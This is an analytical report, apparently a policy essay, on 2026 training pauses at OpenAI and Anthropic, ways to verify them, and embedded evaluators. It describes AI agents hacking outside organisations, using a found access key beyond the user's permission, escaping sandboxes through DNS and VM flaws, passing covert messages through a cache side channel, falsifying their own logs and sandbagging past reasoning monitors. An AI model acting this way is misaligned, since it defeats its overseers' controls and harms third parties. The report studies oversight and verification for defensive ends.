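There is still some reason to believe OpenAI's account. A company gains little by telling customers that its newest model misleads users, and OpenAI lost a product launch shortly before its annual developer conference. But its agents had recently broken into Australian government systems, and its chief executive had just called for slower AI development, so OpenAI had more to gain than usual from looking cautious. An outsider can reasonably believe that the model had these faults without knowing how bad they were or whether they were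 the main reason for the decision.

### Why misbehaviour is harder to check than an exploit

Outsiders can check a software exploit without the model that wrote it. The browser's maker can run Astra's attack against the same version and see whether it takes control. One success proves that the flaw is real, whatever OpenAI's motives for reporting it.

Calling one model more deceptive than another is a claim about how often each deceives, and how often a model behaves a certain way depends on the situation. In AISI's test, a change in the instructions reduced Astra's attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4%. If OpenAI published a transcript of GPT-6.1 Astra lying to a user, readers would learn that it had lied once, but not whether it lied more often than its predecessor or whether OpenAI had picked an unusually bad example.

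Serious misbehaviour can also be rare. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, an automated monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for it 34 times, about once in 1,600 tasks. An evaluator who ran 500 similar tasks would have roughly a 73% chance of seeing none.

Even with a complete transcript, people may disagree about what the user had authorised. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret access key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI counted this as serious misbehaviour because the user had not explicitly allowed Astra to take the key. A less strict judge might have decided that the request to investigate gave Astra permission.

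The model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra voiced this suspicion in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. Reading the model's reasoning also helps less than it used to. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a set of questions and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

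A further problem is that the public cannot use GPT-6.1 Astra, so an evaluator checking Jain's account would need OpenAI to keep that version and provide access to it. The evaluator could then give it and GPT-6 Astra the same tasks, tools and instructions, and have the transcripts judged by people who do not know which model produced them.

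## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders can't see a pause in training, because the work happens in the company's data centres while the public keeps using finished models. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, customers could see that the model did not arrive in October. OpenAI announced three training pauses in August and September 2026, and Anthropic announced one. All four involved reinforcement learning (RL), in which models practise tasks, often with tools such as a web browser.

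| Halt | What stopped | Outside its scope | Duration | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, upcoming models | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Pretraining; models not intended for release | Two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic, higher-risk RL | RL in environments Anthropic considered higher-risk | RL in other environments | Several weeks | 31 August |
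| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | Public products | 20 September to 1 October | By 25 September |

### OpenAI's halts in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributed the company's slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the agents had also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI described its new safety measures to reporters as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve, and not simply a reaction to the breach.

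Immediately after the incident, before pausing RL training, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. The two-week pause gave it time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. OpenAI did not give the pause's start or end date.

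OpenAI's pause covered only models "intended for deployment". The research prototype behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release, so a similar prototype could have kept training under the terms OpenAI announced. The gap was probably smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had by then deactivated that prototype and its new controls on code and internet access also applied to research models. A reader still needs to know the exact scope of a pause, since "OpenAI paused training" would have been a much larger claim.

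OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run. It said it would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. According to *Path to Astra*, the run was on hold until 28 August, ten days after the announcement. Because OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests went well or OpenAI settled for less than it originally wanted.

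OpenAI admitted that it had not previously monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

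OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. In CSET's terms, this is an installment cost, because OpenAI keeps paying it after the pause ends. It would burden an insincere developer more than a two-week delay would, but only if outsiders could check that the monitoring was still on.

### Anthropic's higher-risk environments

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of practice tasks, along with the tools the model may use and the software that scores it. Anthropic was probably responding to break-ins it had disclosed on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during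 misconfigured evaluations.

Anthropic paused training in higher-risk environments, while OpenAI paused training of particular models. Anthropic's approach makes sense if the danger comes mainly from what a model can reach during training. A model that solves mathematics problems in a closed program has less opportunity to attack anyone than one that practises hacking on a network. But this approach also makes the pause harder to check, because Anthropic decides which environments count as higher-risk. An auditor would need training logs showing that nobody had used those environments since the pause began. The auditor would also need a list of environments and their risk ratings dated before the pause, because a later list could leave out environments that had kept running.

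### The September pause and the late news of its end

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to consult an outside chatbot during a search task. It exploited a misconfigured DNS server, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and computers with no other internet access can sometimes still send it requests.

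KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a copy of a Reuters story, dates the incident to 2 September. But The Tribune quotes OpenAI's own post, which gives 1 October as the restart date, 11 days after the pause began. That means the pause began on 20 September, so "2" is probably a typo for "20".

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then announced by 25 September that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Inference means running an existing model. The announcement could mean that all training of these models stopped, or only training in which they used tools. The restart suggests the narrower meaning, since OpenAI said that it had resumed RL training and internal inference but did not mention pretraining. There would have been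 less reason to stop pretraining, because a model at that stage only reads data and has no tools to misuse.

The length of the pause is also uncertain. OpenAI counts 11 days from the incident, but if the other runs stopped only when OpenAI announced the wider pause, they stopped for about six days.

The incident was an early test of the safeguards OpenAI had described in August, and they partly failed. Monitoring flagged the model's behaviour in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under the August rule, staff who could not dismiss a serious alert within half an hour were supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI acknowledged that both its network restrictions and its automatic shutdown had failed. It had restarted its largest run 23 days earlier, after taking time to validate its safeguards. The incident shows that OpenAI could judge itself ready to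 resume and be wrong about an important control, though it doesn't prove that the restart was reckless, since nobody reported that the model had done any damage.

The public learned on 23 October, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that training had resumed. News outlets reported the restart as new that day, which suggests that OpenAI had not announced it earlier. An outsider relying on OpenAI's last announcement would therefore have believed for 22 days, twice the length of the pause itself, that its most advanced training was still on hold. The pause was real, and OpenAI had not promised to announce the restart immediately. But during those weeks people were arguing about whether AI companies should slow down, and some may have cited a pause that was already over.

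### What OpenAI fixed before restarting

OpenAI prepared for the restart by ordering teams of its AI agents to break out of the training environment. The agents succeeded in several ways. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes agents that escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to isolate them. Others communicated secretly by changing the contents of a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. An agent elsewhere could then read the message by measuring how long the data took to load.

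OpenAI had kept some network connections open for logging in and recording measurements. The agents found flaws in almost all of the services involved, and these flaws gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its shutdown system. It also moved all RL training of frontier models to an "offline world", a stored collection of web pages that models can browse without reaching a live site.

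OpenAI reported that the agents had found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. There might still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The second possibility is less reassuring after the delay in September than it would have been in August.

OpenAI intends to keep live internet access out of training until better safeguards justify allowing it. According to Engadget, the company did not say what those safeguards would be. The restriction in place after the September pause is stricter than the rules it replaced, but it has no published end condition.

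### Who confirmed the pauses

No outsider has publicly confirmed that OpenAI's training stopped in either period, or that the company met its conditions for restarting. The evidence is OpenAI's statements and news reports based on them. Many employees must have known whether their training jobs were running, so inventing a pause entirely would have been risky. Exaggerating one would have been much safer, because few employees can see every training run and the announcements left room for exceptions.

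Outsiders can check some facts related to the pause. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without realising that it was a security problem, and had not yet released a new version. They have since published updates and a record of the flaw. This is good evidence that OpenAI seriously tested its environment. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and they can look for traces in their own logs. But neither Brotli's developers nor these organisations can tell whether OpenAI was training a model on 25 September.

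The restart is harder to confirm than the stop because it depends on whether the new safeguards work. METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October and had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, three days before its restart, OpenAI proposed a more orderly way to decide such questions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star". It doubted that a safety case for an AI model could be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of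 capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the documentation would cover:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the scoring software, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. If that rate passes a set limit, the run should not proceed. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide what it is thinking.
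- **Containment.** Developers should use checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, to attack the sandboxes and every service the model might touch.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm.

The guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can later alter them. In August, the outside investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records, a weakness that such storage addresses.

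A safety case usually concerns a finished system, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties it to deployment in a given context. A case for continuing an RL run has to cover a model that training has not yet produced. Evidence that Monday's checkpoint behaves well may not hold for Friday's. The developer therefore has to rely more on containment and monitoring than on the model's good behaviour, and has to renew the argument as the run proceeds.

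The September incident shows how this could help. A simple case for that run might have made three claims: the model was unlikely to seek outside access, it could not get out if it tried, and staff would stop the run quickly if it did get out. The first two were false. The third was partly true, because the monitors noticed quickly but the shutdown was slow. If OpenAI had written down the claims and the evidence for each beforehand, an outsider could have seen which evidence was weak and asked in October what new evidence supported each claim, instead of reading a general assurance that security had improved.

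By 18 November OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. These decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That makes it harder for one team to rush a run. But "may be" does not commit OpenAI to a review, and both bodies belong to the organisation whose decisions they would judge. The September guidelines also cover only RL training, not how a company uses its models afterwards.

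### Four ways to verify a pause

A safety case could explain why a training run should stop or continue, but somebody would still have to check that a run had stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one government could confirm that another was not secretly training a large model. Scher and Thiergart assume that a wealthy state is trying to cheat. A company would usually have fewer ways to cheat, so methods too weak to verify a treaty might be good enough to verify a company's pause.

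**Job and chip-use records.** Large computing clusters record which job used which chips and for how long. An auditor can add up the chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) and see whether the paused run used any. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The developer has to account for enough of its chip-hours that the remainder could not support the forbidden run. This would detect honest mistakes, such as a job that staff forgot to stop, and show work moving from one purpose to another. It misses falsely labeled jobs and chips that are not on the list. The records also reveal much that rivals would like to know, including the next model's size, its training time and how much computing power the company uses for each project.

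**Power readings.** A power meter outside a building can show that thousands of chips have gone idle, while revealing little beyond the site's size and how busy it is. It cannot show what the working chips are doing. More detailed readings might help, because pretraining tends to make thousands of chips work and wait together, while customer demand rises and falls over the day. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell jobs apart from power use alone if the operator wants to deceive. It becomes more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code and can learn what power use each kind of job produces. RL makes this harder still, because much of it consists of a model writing out attempts, which requires nearly the same computation as answering customers.

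**Secure hardware.** A small, protected processor beside each AI chip could record what the chip does and sign the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could detect a change to the record. One version, called FlexHEG, could save snapshots of the chip's memory or limit which other chips it communicates with. Its casing could destroy the chip in response to tampering.

The processor could help outsiders check a pause by regularly signing a hash of the model's weights. Training changes the weights but serving customers doesn't, so a changed hash would expose a training job labelled as customer service. This check would miss training on chips without the device, and anyone who extracted the secret key could forge the records. A developer could also collect a model's attempts during the pause and train on them afterwards, although old attempts are usually less useful.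 Releasing only hashes could protect most secrets, but snapshots of memory might contain the weights themselves. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the device in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

**Partial re-running.** The developer declares what each job did and saves checkpoints along the way. A verifier picks a few segments at random, repeats the computation from one checkpoint, and compares the result with the next. This detects declarations that do not match the work. If 5% of the segments are false and the verifier repeats 60 of them, the chance of catching at least one is

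1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

A verifier can re-run only the jobs that the developer declares. Results may also differ slightly between chips even when the developer is honest, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. RL with a live website would be especially hard to repeat, since the site may respond differently the second time. OpenAI's offline collection of web pages should make this easier. Re-running reveals more to the verifier than the other three methods do, because it requires the code, the data and the weights. Scher and Thiergart therefore want it to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

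They are more optimistic about two low-tech methods. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its chips. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can test many kinds of claim, including some that no device could measure, such as whether managers told staff to continue the work under another name. An auditor checking a company's pause would probably learn more per dollar by reading the job records and questioning the people who run the cluster than by waiting for new hardware.

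### A 100-megawatt site that never slows down

A hypothetical site shows why a power meter is not enough. The site uses 100 megawatts (MW): 80 for chips that train models, 10 for chips that serve customers, and 10 for cooling and other equipment. Each chip uses one kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, so 80,000 chips are training and 10,000 are serving.

The developer announces a pause and moves 70 MW, or 70,000 chips, from training to serving customers. The other 10,000 training chips keep running small jobs that the pause allows.

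| Record | Before the pause | During the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the site's meter | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Chip-hours of training per day | 1.92 million | 0.24 million |
| Chip-hours of serving per day | 0.24 million | 1.92 million |
| Text produced for customers | 1 unit | About 8 units |

The job record shows chips moving from training to serving customers, with training down by seven-eighths and serving up eightfold. The power meter shows no change, so someone watching only the meter might accuse the developer of faking the pause. Turning the chips off would have cut the reading to about 30 MW, or a little less with reduced cooling, but a company with customers waiting has good reason to sell the spare capacity.

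The job record is reliable only if its labels are accurate. A dishonest developer could leave all 80,000 chips training and relabel 70,000 of them as serving. The last row of the table provides a check that doesn't depend on the labels. Eight times as many serving chips should produce about eight times as much text for customers, which the auditor can check against the customers' own bills. If the text had only doubled, that would account for 20,000 chips, and the auditor should ask what the other 60,000 were doing. Some might have been waiting for customers, so the auditor would have to investigate further, and could use signed hashes of the weights to determine whether those chips had been training.

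Even good records leave some chip use unverified. Over 11 days, the site's 90,000 chips provide 23.76 million chip-hours. If the auditor cannot verify 5% of them, that leaves about 1.19 million, enough for roughly 15 hours of the original training. The small jobs that the pause permits use 2.64 million chip-hours, enough for 33 hours. The developer could therefore hide more training in the small jobs than in the gaps in the records, so the auditor should check that these jobs are not pieces of the paused run.

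These checks cover only one site. The developer could stop the run there and continue it from the latest checkpoint in another data centre, perhaps a rented one, and the first site's records would show nothing wrong. To confirm that the whole company has paused, the auditor needs a complete list of the chips it uses, including rented ones, and records from the rented chips' owners.

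## How Anthropic's call for a slowdown was received

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in August 2026, each decided only about its own models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). Within two days the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind each expressed some support. Meta's chief executive, President Trump and Chinese state media rejected the call.

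### Two developments and a forecast

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense when an open letter proposed one in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He now thinks current models show a great deal about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei says two developments changed his mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He says this has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

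Readers can inspect much better evidence for the attack than for the acceleration. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators each published an account of the attack. Amodei links to OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their own work as evidence of the acceleration. Outsiders can measure how fast released models improve, but they cannot see how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research rather than from extra chips or staff.

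Amodei's forecast depends on both developments. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack supports part of this forecast by showing that agents may attack together without being told to. Whether a swarm could keep control of the internet against its defenders depends on how fast AI abilities grow, and the evidence on that is weaker.

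He attaches no probability to the forecast, and it is about what a swarm could do, so a year without such an incident would not refute it. Evaluators could test part of it sooner by measuring whether agents can seize a simulated network and keep control of it while defenders try to remove them.

### What Anthropic bound itself to do

Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which it promised to take whatever its rivals did. In that step, each leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei also said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI later sought significant control over what evaluators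 could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

The second step asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later.

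The essay therefore did not oblige Anthropic to train any model more slowly. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and he opposed American companies slowing down alone while Chinese ones were free to advance. Embedded evaluators can check whether a company keeps its commitments, but Anthropic made no commitment about speed in these three steps. It announced its delay in pretraining only in November. Even then, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation to control its pace.

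### Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

News reports often described the other companies' leaders as agreeing with Amodei, but they supported different things.

| Leader | What he supported | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower progress, without waiting for new laws | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's direction; a standards body outside the companies | Nothing new |
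| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company setting its own pace | Using most of its computing power for products |

In his first reply, which Reece (2026) reproduced in *Pacing the frontier*, Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. A few days later, he said that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and that he would accept slower progress to put measures such as safety cases in place (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He also warned against a single person or company using a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. A slowdown could make that danger worse if it preserved one company's lead.

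Musk did not say which of Amodei's points he thought were right. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to reduce the danger Amodei described, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

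Hassabis said the details needed work and pointed to a plan he published on 14 July. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compares the two proposals. Hassabis wants an American standards body, funded by the industry under federal supervision, that would examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Its tests would be voluntary at first but later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Amodei would instead have the company hire inspectors to work inside it.

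Zuckerberg argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because users will avoid agents that ignore instructions and companies are liable for harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. But liability works best when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can pay, so it is a weaker deterrent against the kind of catastrophe Amodei fears. These incentives also did not prevent an incident in August, mentioned in Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, in which Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a test.

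According to Punto Informatico, Zuckerberg had also argued in August that a policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead. Meta's own experience suggests that a company can recover from a longer delay. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, treated Meta's progress as the end of any hope of pacing the industry, because coordination fails if one party does not comply. This is a serious objection to a formal agreement, but it does not rule out companies slowing down separately, as OpenAI and Meta had both done.

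### Washington and Beijing

Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. This objection is about the race with China and would apply even if Amodei were right about the danger. Trump was more willing to accept inspection. At the end of September, he and several AI companies signed a White House accord that, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

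*China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the proposal a response to Chinese competition. It said Amodei and his allies wanted to hold back China's AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper comparing the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

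The suspicion about China has a basis in Amodei's own plan. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate later. But he can want the United States to stay ahead and still be right about the danger. *China Daily* itself called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and China's standards agency has said that AI might go beyond human control.

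ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* suggests that Chinese analysts look for commercial and political motives and underestimate how sincerely many Americans hold these beliefs. It also describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share the most advanced AI. He also felt unable to stop working on it, because other companies would continue without him.

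### Anthropic's expected share offering

Amodei published his essay shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Olson reported that many expected the offering to be the largest in history, valuing the company at $2 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but noted that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argued that every proposal would benefit Anthropic. The investor Gavin Baker similarly thought that Amodei was sincere and that the plan would be good for Anthropic's business.

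A call to slow down is an unlikely way to attract investors, and Olson reports that markets fell the following Monday, but investors might welcome a slowdown that preserved Anthropic's lead. Alberto points out that Amodei wanted safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it, which makes it less likely that he invented his concern to help the offering.

Anthropic's conduct gives mixed evidence of its sincerity. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, listed actions that seemed to contradict the company's warnings. They included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new policy that dropped earlier commitments to pause alone. Amodei answered with choices that had lost Anthropic money or influence, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell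 to companies based in China. Calvin's list gives outsiders a reason to want a slowdown they can check, but it does not prove insincerity, because a developer may believe in a danger and still add to it if it expects rivals to do so anyway.

### What insiders' agreement adds

In late July, before Amodei's essay, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number later reached 1,386. The letter warns that progress could accelerate beyond human control and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

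OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, cites an early count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. Some employees may have avoided the subject or never seen the letter, so those who did not sign did not necessarily disagree with it.

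These signatures are good evidence that concern is widespread among people who build AI, but they are far from 1,386 independent opinions. Many signers work together, read the same internal results and own shares in the same companies. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each signer estimates the danger, and the errors of any two signers have a correlation of 0.1, an invented figure. The average of *n* such estimates is then as informative as this many independent ones:

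n / (1 + 0.1 × (n − 1)).

For 1,386 signers, the result is about 10. Another thousand signatures would hardly change it.

Agreement between companies is more informative, because employees at Google and OpenAI see different internal evidence. It is most informative when signing appears to go against the signer's interests. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed a letter asking for tools to coordinate a slowdown. Loyalty to Meta does not easily explain his signature, because Zuckerberg prefers to let each company choose its own pace.

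Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he probably gave up money. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania saw Coxon's interviews on Fox and CNN as the point when the issue moved beyond the internet. According to Infobae, Musk called the resignation a set-up days before he endorsed Amodei's essay.

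If Coxon gave up valuable shares, that is good evidence that he meant what he said. But he learned about AI's dangers at the same company as Amodei, so his warning is not independent confirmation of Amodei's. Insiders' opinions are more informative about things they see directly, such as whether AI is speeding up their own research, than about whether a swarm could take over the internet. AI researchers also have no special expertise in relations with China.

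### Three reasons for rejecting the call

Some people rejected the call because they did not believe in the danger. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that people can control AI systems because they build them, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Verification could address this disagreement, because evaluators with access to several companies could count how often agents escape their controls and measure whether AI is speeding up research. If they found few escapes and little acceleration, Amodei would have reason to change his mind.

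*China Daily* doubted Amodei's motives, and David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture reflects a similar distrust. Verification helps because a confirmed test result does not depend on the motives of the company that announced it. However, sceptics also have to trust the evaluator, and Olson reports that critics object to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Even a trusted evaluator could not rule out that a new rule would harm Anthropic's competitors. Olson's evidence of distrust comes from officials, investors and business leaders, so it does not show how common such distrust is among the public.

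A third group accepted the danger but rejected Amodei's remedy. Karpf wants government enforcement because he expects the industry to capture any evaluators it invites in. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". Even if an evaluator confirmed that Anthropic follows all those practices, both objections would remain. More evidence of danger might strengthen them by making voluntary measures look weaker.

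Verification could help address one objection to a slowdown, the fear that China would secretly continue AI development while American companies slowed down. For that, inspectors would have to check Chinese data centres as well as Anthropic's offices. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify.

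## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he committed Anthropic to only one step, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By mid-November both companies had agreements in place, and the evaluators could see far more than most outsiders had seen before. The agreements differ in whom the evaluators may talk to and what they may tell the public. None of the announced agreements lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release.

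### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been checking Anthropic's arguments for about a year before it began working in the company's offices. It reviewed risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and saw material that the public did not. In its first review, METR (2025) found that the public version marked its redactions accurately and that Anthropic's stated reasons justified them on balance.

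METR sometimes agreed with a report's conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people who relied on it (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak. The model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

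In May, METR (2026) criticized another Anthropic report more harshly. The report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, and it relied on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of such automation, suggested that the model could not automate research in this way. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

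These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. But METR relied heavily on evidence from after release, which does not exist for a model that a developer is still training or has withheld. An evaluator of such a model has to depend much more on the developer's own records.

### The pilot at four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one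 but could not make it very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But each could remove its own private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of that information, so readers can't tell whether any company left besides the four that stayed to the end.

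METR disclosed the concessions it made to keep the companies' cooperation. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. One reader commented below the report that the company needs the evaluator less than the evaluator needs the relationship.

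OpenAI tried a closer arrangement in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study its internal monitoring. According to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The researchers wrote a 61-page private report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own.

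### The agreements of October and November

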